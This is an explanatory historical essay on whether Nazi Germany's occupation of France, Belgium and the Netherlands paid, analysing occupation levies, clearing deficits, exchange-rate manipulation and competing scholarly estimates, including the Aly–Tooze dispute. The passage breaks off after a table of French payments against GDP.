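# Whether conquest of industrial economies paid for Nazi Germany

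## What "paying" means, and how Germany took output from the occupied West

Germany invaded France, Belgium and the Netherlands on 10 May 1940. It held most of France and Belgium until 1944 and part of the Netherlands until 1945. Throughout the occupation, it used their factories, farms and workers for its war. After some early looting, it bought most of what it wanted with money it made the three countries supply. Scholars have used this case to test more generally whether a state can profit by conquering a modern industrial economy.

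Conquest can "pay" in a narrow or a full sense. In the narrow sense, it pays when revenue from the occupied country exceeds the cost of collecting it, including the garrison, the police and the officials who keep deliveries coming. In the full sense, the conqueror must also subtract the cost of the campaign that took the country and of the longer fighting that the conquest brought with it. An occupation that yielded 10 billion marks a year and took 1 billion a year to run would pay in the narrow sense, even if the wider war cost 100 billion and ruined the conqueror.

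In *The Great Illusion* (1909), the English writer Norman Angell argued that extracting tribute from a modern economy was impossible. He reasoned that because such an economy's wealth rests on credit and contract, a conqueror who confiscates it destroys it and damages his own finances, while one who respects property gains nothing. The political scientist Peter Liberman, who used "pay" in the narrow sense, argued in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that a ruthless conqueror can take a great deal from a modern industrial society.

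Germany gained control of a large economy in the West. In a chapter of Broadberry and Harrison's *The Economics of the Second World War*, Hein Klemann, an economic historian at Rotterdam, puts the 1938 output of occupied Western Europe, including Denmark and Norway, at about 86 per cent of Germany's. Income per head there was $4,593 in 1990 prices, against $2,161 in the occupied East, so 65 million people in the West produced about a third more than 104 million in the East. France had a higher income per head than Germany. Germany also urgently needed foreign labour, because its own civilian workforce fell from 39 million to 29 million between 1939 and 1944 as the army conscripted men.

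### Seizure, and money printed for the army

Conquest began with looting. Scherner and White list the usual objects in *Paying for Hitler's War*: military equipment, stocks of supplies, and valuables such as works of art. Hermann Göring, who ran Germany's economic plan for rearmament, encouraged looting in France. The economic historian Alan Milward estimated that military equipment made up about a third of the value of all German booty from France, and the Germans took most of the booty in 1940. Requisition was more orderly. An army unit took a building or a stock of goods, and the French state compensated some of the owners at the taxpayer's expense. The other owners bore the loss themselves.

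Klemann explains the limit of looting in terms of stocks and flows. A conqueror can easily carry off a stock of machines or copper, but the factory that used them then stops. Taking a share of the factory's continuing output does less damage and yields more in the long run, but it is harder to arrange because somebody has to pay the workers and buy the coal. Germany improvised its arrangements. Göring had expected the war about five years later than it came, and army officers, party ideologists and occupation authorities each followed their own policies.

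On 3 May 1940, a week before the attack in the West, Germany created the Reichskreditkassen, military credit offices that supplied the army with a special currency. According to a wartime article on the website Lone Sentry, the notes ran from 1 to 50 marks and were legal tender only in the country where the army issued them. The occupier fixed their value in local money as soon as its troops arrived, and local banks had to accept them at that value. Nobody could spend them in Germany or change them into Reichsmarks (RM), the ordinary German currency, so any inflation they caused would stay abroad.

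German soldiers used the notes to empty the shops within days. *Het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden in de Tweede Wereldoorlog* (De Jong, 1972) quotes the novelist Antoon Coolen, who watched soldiers near Eindhoven buy toothpaste by the gross, bicycle tyres, fountain pens, sardines and butter. Afterwards he saw bare village shops with laundry baskets full of paper money. The army forbade outright theft. A German officer told a Dutch prisoner of war that two soldiers caught stealing, one with a few boxes of cigarettes, had been shot on the spot.

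The shopkeeper lost little money on the sale. He exchanged the notes for guilders at his bank, and they ended up with the Dutch central bank. When the central bank sent them on to Berlin, according to tweedewereldoorlog.nl's *Reichskredit-kassenscheine*, no money came back, and the Dutch Treasury had to absorb the loss. Similarly, the Banque de France redeemed the notes in francs and charged them to the French government as part of the costs of occupation. The authorities gradually withdrew the notes from use in France between April 1941 and December 1943, by which time Germany had better ways to obtain goods.

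### Occupation costs

Armies had long made defeated countries pay for the troops occupying them. In 1940 Germany turned this custom into a general levy. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) describes how German negotiators told the French they would owe RM 20 million a day, far more than the troops could cost. When the French protested, Hans Hemmen, the head of the German economic delegation, reminded them of the reparations Germany had had to pay under the Treaty of Versailles. The French objected that with so much money the Germans could buy the whole of France.

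At the official rate of 20 francs to the mark, the levy of RM 20 million a day was 400 million francs. Over a year it came to 146 billion francs (RM 7.3 billion), about a third of France's 1939 output of 433 billion francs.

The Banque de France credited the money to an account in the name of the Reichskreditkassen, so no francs crossed the border. The French state, whose government now sat at Vichy, owed the bank the same amount and had to find it by taxing, borrowing or letting the money supply grow. German offices in France drew on the account to buy whatever they liked. Germany had similar accounts at the Nederlandsche Bank and the National Bank of Belgium. The "occupation costs" included much that had nothing to do with occupation. Scherner and White, citing research by Marcel Boldorf and Scherner, report that a considerable share of the French payments went to the war on the Eastern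 Front.

The sums Germany spent from this account are a better guide to how much French output it took than the sums France credited, because Germany obtained goods only when it spent the credits. At first the francs came in faster than German buyers could spend them. In May 1941 Germany cut the charge to RM 15 million (300 million francs) a day, in response to the unspent balance, French protests and an offer of French-owned shares in Polish and Balkan firms that Berlin wanted. When the expected quick victory over the Soviet Union did not come, Germany mobilised its whole economy and soon drained the account. On 15 December 1942 it raised the charge to RM 25 million (500 million francs) a day, or 182.5 billion francs a year.

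### Clearing

Clearing began before the war. After Germany in effect left the gold standard in 1931, it could no longer settle its trade deficits in gold or foreign currency, so it made agreements under which each country kept its own account of their trade. A German firm that bought Romanian wheat paid marks into an account in Berlin, and a Romanian firm that bought German machines paid Romanian currency into an account at home. As long as these payments matched in value, each country could pay its exporters from what its importers had paid in, and no money had to cross the border.

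When Germany bought more from a trading partner than it sold, marks that the partner could use only for German goods accumulated in Berlin, a balance known as the clearing deficit. Scherner and White explain that the partner could then make its own exporters wait, ration their payments, or pay them in full in national currency. Romania made them wait. Its central bank refused to buy the marks until an importer of German goods asked for them, so the exporter was in effect lending to Germany. Hungary paid in full, and its central bank carried the unpaid marks. In the slump of the 1930s, paying in full had an advantage, because the new money could put idle factories and workers back to work. The economist Larry Neal has argued that this gain might outweigh the cost of the credit.

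The occupied countries of the West followed the Hungarian pattern, on terms that Germany dictated. Their exporters were paid at once in French francs, Belgian francs or guilders, and their governments or central banks held the claim on Berlin. In Belgium a new bank, the Emissiebank in Brussels, advanced the money to producers and also paid for a large part of what German agents bought on the black market.

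Clearing was the smaller channel for France, but Germany still owed it 118.8 billion francs on this account at the end of 1943. That December Pierre Cathala, the Vichy finance minister, defended the system by arguing that Germany would one day repay and, more realistically, that clearing kept production in France that Germany might otherwise have moved across the Rhine.

### One order of lorries, paid for in two ways

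Take a French manufacturer who sells lorries to the German army for 1 million francs (the price is invented).

If the army pays from the occupation account, it instructs the Banque de France to move 1 million francs from the Reichskreditkassen's balance to the manufacturer's bank. The manufacturer pays his workers and his steel supplier and keeps the rest. Germany has the lorries and owes nothing, while the French state owes its own central bank the million francs it put into the account.

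If the order goes through clearing, the German buyer pays RM 50,000 into the account in Berlin. The French side pays the manufacturer 1 million francs and books a claim of RM 50,000 on Germany. It can use that claim only when someone in France wants German goods and Germany is willing to send them.

| | From the occupation account | Through clearing |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer receives | 1 million francs | 1 million francs |
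| Germany owes France afterwards | nothing | RM 50,000, on paper |
| The French public carries | a debt of its state to the Banque de France | new francs, backed by marks it cannot freely spend |

For the manufacturer there is nothing to choose between them. The difference lies in Germany's debt, which in the event was worth very little.

Both transactions depended on the exchange rate. On 20 May 1940, while the fighting continued, the Germans proclaimed that a mark of occupation money was worth 20 francs, and they later made this the official rate for the Reichsmark. Milward estimated that this rate overvalued the mark by 50 per cent by the dollar rates of June 1940, and by 54 to 63 per cent by the 1939 rates against the pound. On the lowest estimate, the mark was worth about 13.3 francs, so lorries priced at 1 million francs should have cost RM 75,000. At the official rate they cost RM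 50,000, a discount of one third. On the highest estimate, the discount was nearly 39 per cent.

In clearing, the discount reduced what Germany owed. The French still paid their manufacturer a million francs, but they booked a claim of RM 50,000 where a fair rate would have given them 75,000. If they ever spent it on German goods, they would get a third less for their lorries. In the occupation account, where Germany got the francs for nothing, the rate enlarged the levy instead. Berlin set the charge in round sums of marks. RM 20 million a day came to 400 million francs, but would have been 267 million at the fair rate of 13.3 francs to the mark. A private soldier with 10 marks could likewise buy 200 francs' worth of goods instead of 133.

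The exchange rate also helps explain why French firms sold willingly to Germany. A German buyer could offer 1.2 million francs for the same lorries, a fifth above their price, and still spend only RM 60,000. Where price controls allowed such offers, manufacturers had good reason to prefer German customers to French ones. Vichy wanted to tax away the profits on exports to Germany, but the Germans resisted, and the tax stayed low.

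A firm could do well out of a trade that impoverished its country. A French firm that sold lorries to the Germans received money as in any ordinary sale, but France as a whole lost the lorries and got either its own francs back or a claim on Berlin. The loss fell on everyone who used francs, through higher taxes, a larger public debt, or wages and savings that bought less because there were more francs and fewer goods. Klemann finds that profits and investment rose in the occupied West, and that in 1941 the region reached full employment for the first time since 1929. A French inspector of finances named Arnoult wrote in 1959 that the Germans had always paid properly, but "with the money that they stole from us". His description is accurate except that it leaves out the looting of 1940.

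Evidence on individual firms is limited. After the liberation, people in many countries preferred not to discuss economic collaboration. Scherner and White note that people in Denmark hushed up good wartime profits because these did not fit the story of general suffering.

Angell's argument does not quite cover this case. He thought a conqueror could either confiscate property and wreck the credit system, or respect property and gain nothing. Germany respected its suppliers' property, left the banks open, honoured the contracts, and made the public pay through the central bank. Angell did argue in a separate chapter that war indemnities were futile, using the French payment to Germany after the war of 1870–71 as his example. But occupation costs were an unusual indemnity, because France paid them daily in its own currency, with no fixed total, and Germany spent the money in France.

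### Transferred orders and labour

German ministries and armed services placed contracts with firms in the occupied countries for goods made to German specifications, because buying what was already for sale did not get Germany the particular things it needed. These transferred orders (*Verlagerung* in German) grew in importance after Albert Speer became minister of munitions in 1942.

A transferred order determined what a factory made and for whom, but the firm was still paid in francs from the occupation account or through clearing. Adding the value of transferred orders to the totals for those two channels therefore counts the same goods twice.

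The remaining channel was labour, which Germany drew first from prisoners of war. It captured about two million French soldiers, released nearly half after the armistice, and put the others to work. In September 1941 there were 952,000 French prisoners in Germany and fewer than 50,000 French civilian workers. In 1942 Fritz Sauckel, whom Hitler had put in charge of finding labour, demanded skilled men. Pierre Laval, by then the leading minister at Vichy, proposed that one prisoner come home for every three workers who went to Germany. Too few volunteered. A decree of September 1942 made men from 18 to 50, and unmarried women from 21 to 35 who worked fewer than 30 hours, liable for conscription, and in February 1943 Vichy introduced compulsory labour service for men born in 1920, 1921 and 1922. By the autumn of 1943 about 1.4 million French people, including prisoners, were working in Germany,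 roughly a tenth of the French labour force.

A French or Dutch civilian in a German factory earned marks and sent some of them home, but his family could not spend marks. For the Dutch, Economisch-Statistische Berichten (1941), an economic weekly published under the occupation, lists these remittances among the payments that built up the surplus with Germany. The Dutch side supplied the guilders and took a claim on Berlin in return. Germany thus had the man's work while his own country advanced the part of his wages that he sent home.

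Sauckel's labour draft also sent workers to Germany whom Speer needed in France to fill transferred orders. Speer responded by giving selected French factories a protected status that exempted their workers from the draft.

### The Dutch currency frontier

In the Netherlands, clearing ended within the first year of the occupation. S. Rosenberg explained the change in Economisch-Statistische Berichten on 23 April 1941. Before the war the guilder had been freely convertible and the mark had not, and the Dutch had set up clearing with Germany to protect Dutch creditors whose money was stuck there. After the invasion the Netherlands had exchange controls of its own, clearing with Germany expanded from trade to all payments, and the occupier removed the barriers between the two countries one by one. From November 1940 residents of Germany could transfer RM 5,000 a month to the Netherlands without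 a permit. From 1 January 1941 German goods entered duty-free. On 1 April 1941 the occupation authorities abolished the currency frontier.

That ended clearing with Germany, because clearing is needed only when exchange controls prevent people from paying each other directly, and no controls remained between the two countries. The step also suited German officials' plans for a postwar European trading bloc with the mark as its leading currency. The Netherlands was the first of the three countries they brought so close to it.

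A fixed rate of 75.36 guilders for 100 marks replaced clearing, and the central bank took in all the marks it was offered. Rosenberg called it practically a monetary union. Anyone in Germany could now pay a Dutch supplier in marks or buy Dutch securities without asking permission, although purchases of holdings in Dutch companies above 100,000 guilders still needed the consent of the German Reichskommissar, who governed the country. Rosenberg expected Dutch exports to Germany to exceed imports. He foresaw that suppliers would sell the extra marks to their banks, which would sell them to the Nederlandsche Bank for newly created guilders. The Nederlandsche Bank could not ask Germany to settle in gold.

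By the summer the central bank's weekly returns had confirmed what he had said. Economisch-Statistische Berichten compared the two arrangements in its 30 July issue. Until April the Dutch Treasury had borrowed guilders by issuing short-term paper, paid the exporters with them, and held the claim on the German clearing office. After April the Treasury was no longer involved. The central bank's "foreign bills", the heading under which most of its claims on Germany now appeared, rose from 28 million guilders on 31 March to 380 million on 21 July. At the official rate the increase is about RM 467 million in sixteen weeks, or some RM 4 million a day. The journal attributed most of the rise to the end of clearing.

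The guilders that the central bank paid out flowed into the commercial banks, which could do little with them except lend them to the Dutch Treasury, and between the end of April and late July the central bank's own holdings of Treasury paper fell from 226 million guilders to 24 million. The central bank was exchanging claims on its own government for claims on Germany, although Dutch public finance looked healthier on the surface.

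The change also affects the figures. A French or Belgian clearing deficit measures goods and services that Germany had received but not paid for. After 1 April 1941, unpaid Dutch deliveries appear instead as marks in the vaults and accounts of the Nederlandsche Bank, so comparing clearing deficits alone makes the Dutch contribution look much smaller than it was.

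## What the financial ledgers add up to

The marks at the Nederlandsche Bank were one entry among many. By 1944 Germany had taken money from occupied territories across Europe, under headings that varied by country, and a research office working for the German armed forces had tried to convert everything into a single sum in Reichsmarks. Historians still rely on its total when they estimate what the occupied countries contributed to the German war.

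### The tally of March 1944

The Forschungsstelle für Wehrwirtschaft (Research Office for the War Economy) was legally an independent scientific institute, but it took its assignments, and apparently its budget, from the economic staff of the Armed Forces High Command. Its report on the occupied territories' payments up to 31 March 1944 survived in the files of the American military government in Germany, among papers on what the Germans had to pay for the Allied occupation after 1945. Christoph Buchheim, who published the complete text in 1986 in *Die besetzten Länder im Dienste der deutschen Kriegswirtschaft während des Zweiten Weltkriegs*, suspects the Americans kept it for comparison, because West Germans were complaining loudly about their own occupation costs. Before 1986, historians had used a shortened version from the Nuremberg documents, which lacked the summary, the notes on method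 and the estimate of booty.

The staff wrote for a military client that wanted to know what Germany had received. They were not trying to persuade a court, and they left politics out. Buchheim calls their totals the "best" available, and puts the word in quotation marks because the office admitted large gaps.

It identified contributions worth RM 77.8 billion and added a flat RM 7 to 12 billion for things it could not measure, for a total of RM 85 to 90 billion. France, the Netherlands and Belgium supplied RM 56.4 billion of the identified sum, or 73 per cent.

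| RM billion, to 31 March 1944 | Occupation costs | Clearing and similar credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 27.9 | 7.1 | 35.1 |
| Netherlands | 7.8 | 4.3 | 12.0 |
| Belgium | 5.3 | 4.0 | 9.3 |
| The three together | 41.0 | 15.4 | 56.4 |

Belgium lent Germany three-quarters as much through clearing as it paid in occupation costs. In France the proportion was only a quarter, so comparing occupation costs alone understates Belgium's contribution relative to France's.

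Besides paying for the troops in the country, the Netherlands paid "external" occupation costs of RM 2.15 billion between 1941 and 1944, partly in gold, until it ran out, and partly in marks it had earned from Germany. There was no Dutch clearing deficit to record after April 1941, so the office instead counted the marks that the Nederlandsche Bank held in Germany. These had reached RM 5.12 billion by March 1944, nearly all of it lent on to the German Treasury. The office guessed that Germans had spent a fifth of this money on the Dutch black market, at six times the normal price, so it cut the figure to RM 4.26 billion.

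The office counted clearing deficits as gains, as it did occupation costs, although the deficits were legally German debts. Later events support that choice, because the London Debt Agreement of 1953 deferred all such claims against West Germany until a final settlement of reparations, and Buchheim wrote in 1986 that nothing had changed since.

The office left out German-occupied Italy and everything from the regions that Germany had annexed, including the coal of Upper Silesia and the iron ore of Lorraine. For foreigners working in Germany, it counted little more than the wages they sent home. This undervalued the work of civilians, and even more that of prisoners of war, who had hardly anything to send. The office also left out billets in France because it had no figure for them. The account stops in March 1944, although Germany continued to receive French and Belgian output for months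 afterward.

The ledgers are weakest on unpaid seizures. The office put all the booty of the war at RM 1 billion, but could document only RM 640 million. That sum covers raw materials and part-finished goods (RM 433 million), captured cash (RM 131 million) and weapons (RM 77 million), with the weapons figure covering only those of the Czech army in 1939. The tally assigns no value to the arms that Germany took from the French, Belgian and Dutch armies, although they were a large part of the booty from France. The records for raw materials were also incomplete. The company that sold captured materials reported net proceeds of RM 228 million for all of the West. When the office multiplied the quantities that the German military commander reported for France alone by German prices, it got RM 255 million.

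All these gaps make the total too low, and the office described its RM 77.8 billion as a lower limit. Its supplement of RM 7 to 12 billion to cover the gaps is a rough guess, and the difference between the low and high figures is larger than Norway's whole contribution.

### What the francs bought

The office wanted the "real value" of what Germany had got, meaning roughly what the same goods would have cost in Germany. It didn't convert francs to marks at the official rate of 20 to 1, because that rate was itself a means of extraction. Instead, it started from the exchange rates of 1929, the last year of orderly currency markets, and adjusted them for changes in wholesale prices in each country since then.

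The office's rate for France was 9.9 marks per 100 francs in 1940, against an official rate of 5, so German buyers who paid official French prices got almost twice the value the books recorded. French inflation then eroded this advantage. The office's rate fell to 7.7 marks in 1941 and 6.4 in 1942, and from 1943 it matched the official one.

Black-market buying had the opposite effect. The office estimated that French black-market prices were four times the official level in 1941, six times in 1942 and eight times from 1943. It had firm figures only for the official buying campaign run by a Colonel Veltjens, who spent RM 1,555 million in France on goods that the office valued at RM 318 million, about a fifth of what he paid. For the rest it relied on assumptions. Soldiers' personal spending made up 18 to 25 per cent of all German spending in France, and the office assumed that half of it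 went to the black market in most years. It also assumed that the army paid double the official price for a tenth of its materials, and that three-quarters of the occupation notes smuggled in from other countries ended up with black marketeers.

| France, occupation account | Francs drawn (billion) | At the official rate (RM billion) | "Real value" (RM billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 35.2 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
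| 1941 | 101.7 | 5.1 | 7.5 |
| 1942 | 157.4 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| 1943 | 196.0 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| January–March 1944 | 45.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Total | 535.8 | 26.8 | 27.9 |

Between 1941 and 1943, the amount of francs Germany drew nearly doubled, but on these assumptions the real value of what they bought rose by only 1 per cent. Germany was paying higher prices for much the same quantity of goods, so the financial figures alone give the false impression that it was extracting more each year.

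The two totals at the foot of the table differ by only 4 per cent because cheap purchases in the first two years happened to offset expensive ones in the last two. The German military commander in France concluded in April 1944 that black-market buying had kept Germany from realising even the official RM 26.8 billion. The office thought him too pessimistic, but neither knew how much of the money had gone to the black market.

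According to the office's tables, German buyers spent 94.8 billion francs on the black market, which was 18 per cent of everything they drew, and got 3 per cent of the real value. At official prices the same francs would have bought about RM 5.5 billion worth of goods instead of RM 0.85 billion, a loss of about RM 4.6 billion. The report itself gives a loss of RM 6.4 billion, apparently because it included the francs spent at double prices and left out the goods they had bought. The loss is partly notional, because producers were withholding goods from the official market and the office doubted that Germany could have bought them at the official price.

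The choice of 1929 as the base year also matters. If French goods were already 10 per cent cheaper or more expensive than German ones that year, the value of purchases at official prices shifts by RM 2.6 billion. Still, this method is better than making too little allowance for how prices had diverged, as Buchheim says the American bombing survey and the Bank for International Settlements did when they totalled the contributions.

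The office counted francs only when Germany drew them, so its figures for the early years omit unspent balances. In 1941 Germany drew RM 5.1 billion, less than a full year's charge even at the reduced rate of RM 15 million a day. In 1942 it drew RM 7.9 billion against charges of about RM 5.6 billion, and in 1943 it drew RM 9.8 billion against RM 9.1 billion. Germany could thus spend the early balances later, but they lost value in the meantime. A hundred francs bought goods worth 9.9 marks in 1940 and 6.4 in 1942, and far less on the black market. Adding up the daily charges therefore dates Germany's revenue too early and values it too highly.

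### A share of what?

Hein Klemann and Sergei Kudryashov's *Occupied Economies* (2012) extends the tally to the end of 1944. Klemann's later chapter for Broadberry and Harrison gives the book's total as RM 93.6 billion, of which RM 75.6 billion, or 81 per cent, came from western Europe. (The chapter's table prints 78 per cent, which does not follow from its figures.) Including unpaid booty and forced labour raises the total to RM 118.2 billion, or 28.6 per cent of the cost of Germany's war.

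These figures imply that the war cost Germany about RM 413 billion, of which payments alone covered 22.6 per cent. The other 6 percentage points come from goods that nobody paid for and from labour whose value depends on how one prices forced work. Adding labour to the payments can also count some wages twice. Buchheim faults the East German historian Dietrich Eichholtz for adding the whole contribution of foreign workers to occupation costs and clearing, because the clearing accounts already included the wages sent home.

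Other estimates are close. Adam Tooze's *Solicitous dictatorship* puts the foreign contribution at about 25 per cent, a figure he had reached earlier in *The Wages of Destruction*, his history of the Nazi economy, using data collected by Mark Harrison. Scherner and White give a range of a quarter to a third. Their range adds limited support because it comes from Klemann and Kudryashov's book, and Klemann cites the 1944 tally. Tooze's figure predates that book and is the best independent check.

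Buchheim compared occupation costs with the German state's tax revenue and spending. Together with similar levies on the Czech lands and occupied Poland, these costs came to RM 52 billion by March 1944. That was a third of what the state had raised in taxes since the start of the war, but only about a tenth of what it had spent. The shares differ because the state borrowed so much of the money it spent. Buchheim deliberately left out clearing because it also brought in goods for private German buyers, whereas occupation costs mostly paid for things that the German budget would otherwise have had to cover.

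Buchheim's third ratio compares all the contributions of 1940 to 1943 with all the goods at Germany's disposal, civilian and military, and comes to about 13 per cent. This is compatible with Tooze's 25 per cent. Broadberry and Harrison note that the Second World War took 50 to 70 per cent of the national income of the major economies. If half of Germany's goods went to the war, a contribution equal to 13 per cent of all goods equals 26 per cent of the war's share. If 70 per cent did, it equals 19 per cent. Buchheim thinks the 13 per cent understates the foreign contribution, because deliveries from abroad relieved shortages, above all of labour, that would have held back German production.

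| Estimate | Foreign contribution counted | Measured against | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchheim | Occupation costs and similar levies | German tax revenue | about 33% |
| Buchheim | Occupation costs and similar levies | All German state spending | about 10% |
| Buchheim | All contributions, 1940–43 | All goods available to Germany | about 13% |
| Klemann | Payments to the end of 1944 | Cost of the war | 22.6% |
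| Klemann | Payments, booty and forced labour | Cost of the war | 28.6% |
| Tooze | Contributions of occupied Europe | Cost of the war | 25% |

How far conquest helped Germany fight is best measured as a share of the cost of the war. A sound estimate of that share is a quarter, within a few percentage points either way. Klemann considers this a poor result, arguing that the western countries alone should have supplied around 40 per cent of what the war required, given the size of their economies.

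Germany's wartime trade figures show almost no gain from conquest. In March 1944 the Reich Ministry of Finance told the press that Germany's trade with its partners and the occupied countries had been in balance. By these figures, western Europe's net deliveries in 1942 were about 1 per cent of German output. Davie's *The contribution of Occupied Europe to the German wartime economy* traces the figures into histories published as late as 2018 and lists the faults historians have found in them. The statisticians used forced exchange rates. They also left out what the army brought in, because the army paid no customs duty. Much of what Germany took never crossed its border, since troops used it in France or on the Eastern Front. Scherner and White similarly point out that Germany spent most of the money in the occupation accounts inside the occupied countries, so it barely affected the trade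 balance.

### Aly's 70 per cent

Götz Aly's figure, which attracted the most public attention, is nearly three times as high. Aly, a German journalist and historian, argued in *Hitlers Volksstaat* (2005, in English *Hitler's Beneficiaries*) that the Nazi regime bought the loyalty of ordinary Germans with stolen goods. He estimated that ordinary Germans paid 10 per cent of the cost of the war, German business and the well-off paid 20 per cent, and the remaining 70 per cent came from plunder, first of the Jews of Germany and Austria and then of the rest of Europe.

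In his article *The world at war Germany*, Aly maintained that Hitler had spared farmers, workers, clerks and lower officials any serious war tax, in sharp contrast to Britain and the United States. But property owners had to pay an exceptional tax of RM 8 billion at the end of 1942. Soldiers' wives often had more money than before the war, and their husbands sent parcels home from the occupied countries.

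The 70 per cent figure depends on excluding the money that the German state borrowed from Germans. Suppose that a war costs 100 marks (the sums are invented, but they fit the percentages on both sides of the dispute). The government raises 4 marks in taxes from ordinary citizens and 8 from business and the rich, plunders 28, and borrows the remaining 60 from its own people. Plunder has paid for 28 per cent of the war. If one excludes the loan, the government's income is 40 marks, of which plunder makes up 70 per cent, taxes on business and the rich 20 per cent, and taxes on ordinary citizens 10 per cent.

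Aly set the loans aside because, he argued, Germans would never have had to bear the debt. He headed one section of his book "virtual war debts". In his exchange with Tooze, he wrote that credit from the German capital market let the regime "postpone" the "real burden" on its people, and that the regime meant to impose these debts on the "enslaved populations" of Europe as soon as it could.

Tooze rejects this because a country cannot fight with goods it has not yet produced. If a German worker put 100 marks into a savings bank in 1942, the bank lent them to the state, which bought shells. The steel and labour in those shells came out of that year's production, and with the whole economy at full employment they were no longer available for bicycles or housing. The worker went without 100 marks' worth of goods in 1942, just as he would have done if the state had taxed him. The state promised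 to repay the loan later, but any repayment would have had to come out of later production, at somebody else's expense. Although one person can spend more now by borrowing from another who spends less, a whole society can do so only by borrowing from outside, and what Germany borrowed from outside, through clearing, is already part of the foreign contribution.

Officials in Berlin understood this at the time, according to Tooze. He quotes the memoirs of Hitler's finance minister, Lutz Schwerin von Krosigk, who dismissed the idea that debt shifts the cost of a war to later generations. Schwerin von Krosigk wrote that the armed forces could use only existing stocks or current production.

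Tooze also points out an inconsistency in Aly's accounting. When Germany paid for French goods with loans that it forced on the French authorities, Aly rightly counted the whole amount as an immediate burden on France, since the French lost the goods at once. But German savers also gave up goods at once, and Aly counted their loans as no burden.

Aly and Tooze debated the figures in the Berlin daily taz in March 2005. Aly's reply was published under a headline to the effect that he had calculated differently, not wrongly, with a summary correctly noting that his result depends on taking the state's war revenues as the base. The 70 per cent figure may be right for the German state's war income apart from loans, but it does not measure who paid for the war, so it cannot support Aly's argument that ordinary Germans hardly did. When Tooze counts the loans, Germans bore 72 to 75 per cent of the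 cost themselves.

Tooze also makes a weaker argument. He writes that no war has ever drawn 70 per cent of its resources from outside, and that the international order would be wildly unstable if aggressors could expect that much. This is a good reason to be suspicious of Aly's figure, but it assumes part of what is in dispute. Tooze's argument about loans refutes Aly without it.

Economic historians sided with Tooze. Johannes Bähr, in *Die Legende von der "Wohlfühldiktatur"* (2005), called Aly's figure for the transfers from occupied countries a plain calculation error. Buchheim, who had published the 1944 tally, wrote about Aly's "many calculation errors" that autumn. The same journal issue included another critique, Hachtmann's *Öffentlichkeitswirksame Knallfrösche* (2005).

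Bähr also explains why Germans lent the state so much. The state had closed off shares and property as investments, and rationing left people with wages they could not spend. From the end of 1941, the state also offered tax relief on special "iron" savings accounts. Aly had taken the growth of savings as a sign of trust in the regime, but Germans who put money aside in 1942 would have had little else to do with it whether or not they trusted Hitler.

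Evidence on living standards also counts against Aly's book, whose blurb claims that Germans were better off during the war than ever before. Bähr cites research by Jörg Baten and Andrea Wagner, who found that mortality rose in Germany after 1933 and that children became shorter on average, which they link mainly to cuts in food imports. During the war, bread was poor and rationed. Bähr sees the parcels soldiers sent home as evidence of shortage in Germany, because families with well-stocked shops would not have needed butter from France. He accepts that plunder kept Germans from going hungry as they had in the First World War. That helped the regime a great deal, but it did not make Germans prosperous.

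Aly's account of how the tax burden was split between rich and poor Germans has a similar weakness. Taxes on business did rise faster than taxes on wages, but Tooze, drawing on work by Mark Spoerer, points out that firms paid more because government orders had sharply raised their profits. Bähr adds that firms could easily hide part of the gain in undisclosed reserves. Still, Buggeln, in *Was Nazi Germany an "Accommodating Dictatorship"?*, credits Aly with bringing tax policy into the general history of the regime, where the major surveys had left it out.

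### Whether the money went on the occupation itself

If Aly had been right, the victims would have covered most of the cost of the war, and conquest would have come close to paying in the full sense. A quarter of the cost is far too little for that. Conquest may still have paid in the narrow sense, but we can't tell yet because every total so far is gross. About RM 50 billion of the 1944 tally consists of occupation costs. If Germany had needed all that money to feed, house and pay the troops who held the occupied countries down, the economic gain from conquest would have been close to nothing.

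*France's Occupation Costs and the War in the East* (Boldorf and Scherner 2012) traces a share of the payments from France, the largest payer, to the war against the Soviet Union. This is direct evidence that the garrison in France did not absorb all the payments. That share was effectively tribute, and it counts as revenue without any deduction for a garrison.

Some of the rest was also a gain. A German division resting in France would have needed food anywhere, so feeding it at French expense saved the German budget money. Buchheim's comparison with tax revenue relies on this reasoning, but it does not hold for everything the occupation account paid for. The account also paid French firms to pour concrete for the Atlantic Wall, the line of coastal defences against an Allied landing. Germany needed these defences only because it was holding the French coast, yet the office counted the spending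 as a contribution to Germany at its full real value.

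## How much of French, Belgian and Dutch output was taken

The burden on an occupied country is the output it gives up, whether or not Germany benefited from it, so French spending on the Atlantic Wall counts in full. The usual measure is the country's payments to Germany divided by its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year. In 1943 France paid Germany 273.6 billion francs and its GDP, by the official statistics, was 493 billion, which gives an extraction rate of 55.5 per cent.

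The same records also support rates of 37, 30 and about 47 per cent for 1943, depending on what one counts as a payment, which year's output one divides by, and whether one accepts the official output figure.

Occupation costs alone came to 37 per cent of French output, since the levy of 500 million francs a day added up to 182.5 billion over the year. Most of the other 91 billion was clearing credit, and the rest was smaller items such as a billion francs a month for the Italian occupation zone. Germany never repaid the clearing credit, so leaving it out understates what France lost.

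France's payments to Germany in 1943 equalled about 30 per cent of its pre-war output. Occhino and colleagues report that French inflation ran at 17 to 24 per cent a year, even at official prices. If prices rose by a steady 20 per cent a year, the 1943 payments were worth 132 billion francs of 1939, when France produced 433 billion. The payments were a much larger share of 1943 output because the economy had shrunk. By the same rough arithmetic, French output in 1943 was worth only 238 billion francs of 1939, or 45 per cent less than in 1939.

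The rate on pre-war output is the better guide to whether conquest paid, because it shows what the conqueror gets from the economy he set out to conquer. The rate on current output shows how heavily he is exploiting the economy, but it can rise just because output falls. Take an invented example in which a conquered economy produces 100 and yields 30 to the conqueror. If it shrinks to 60 and still yields 30, the rate on current output rises from 30 to 50 per cent, but the conqueror gets no more than before.

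The 47 per cent figure allows for goods that French producers hid from the authorities.

### France

Occhino and colleagues took their figures for the payments from Milward's history of the French wartime economy and those for GDP from a study by the economists Carré, Dubois and Malinvaud. White's *The Long Shadow of Vichy* reprints their series from the journal version of the paper, *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2008), and every figure matches the 2006 working paper.

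| | GDP (billion francs) | Payments (billion francs) | Payments, % of same year's GDP | Levy alone, % of same year's GDP | Payments, % of 1939 GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 419 | 81.6 | 19.5 | 18 | 16 |
| 1941 | 392 | 144.3 | 36.8 | 31 | 23 |
| 1942 | 424 | 156.7 | 36.9 | 27 | 21 |
| 1943 | 493 | 273.6 | 55.5 | 37 | 30 |
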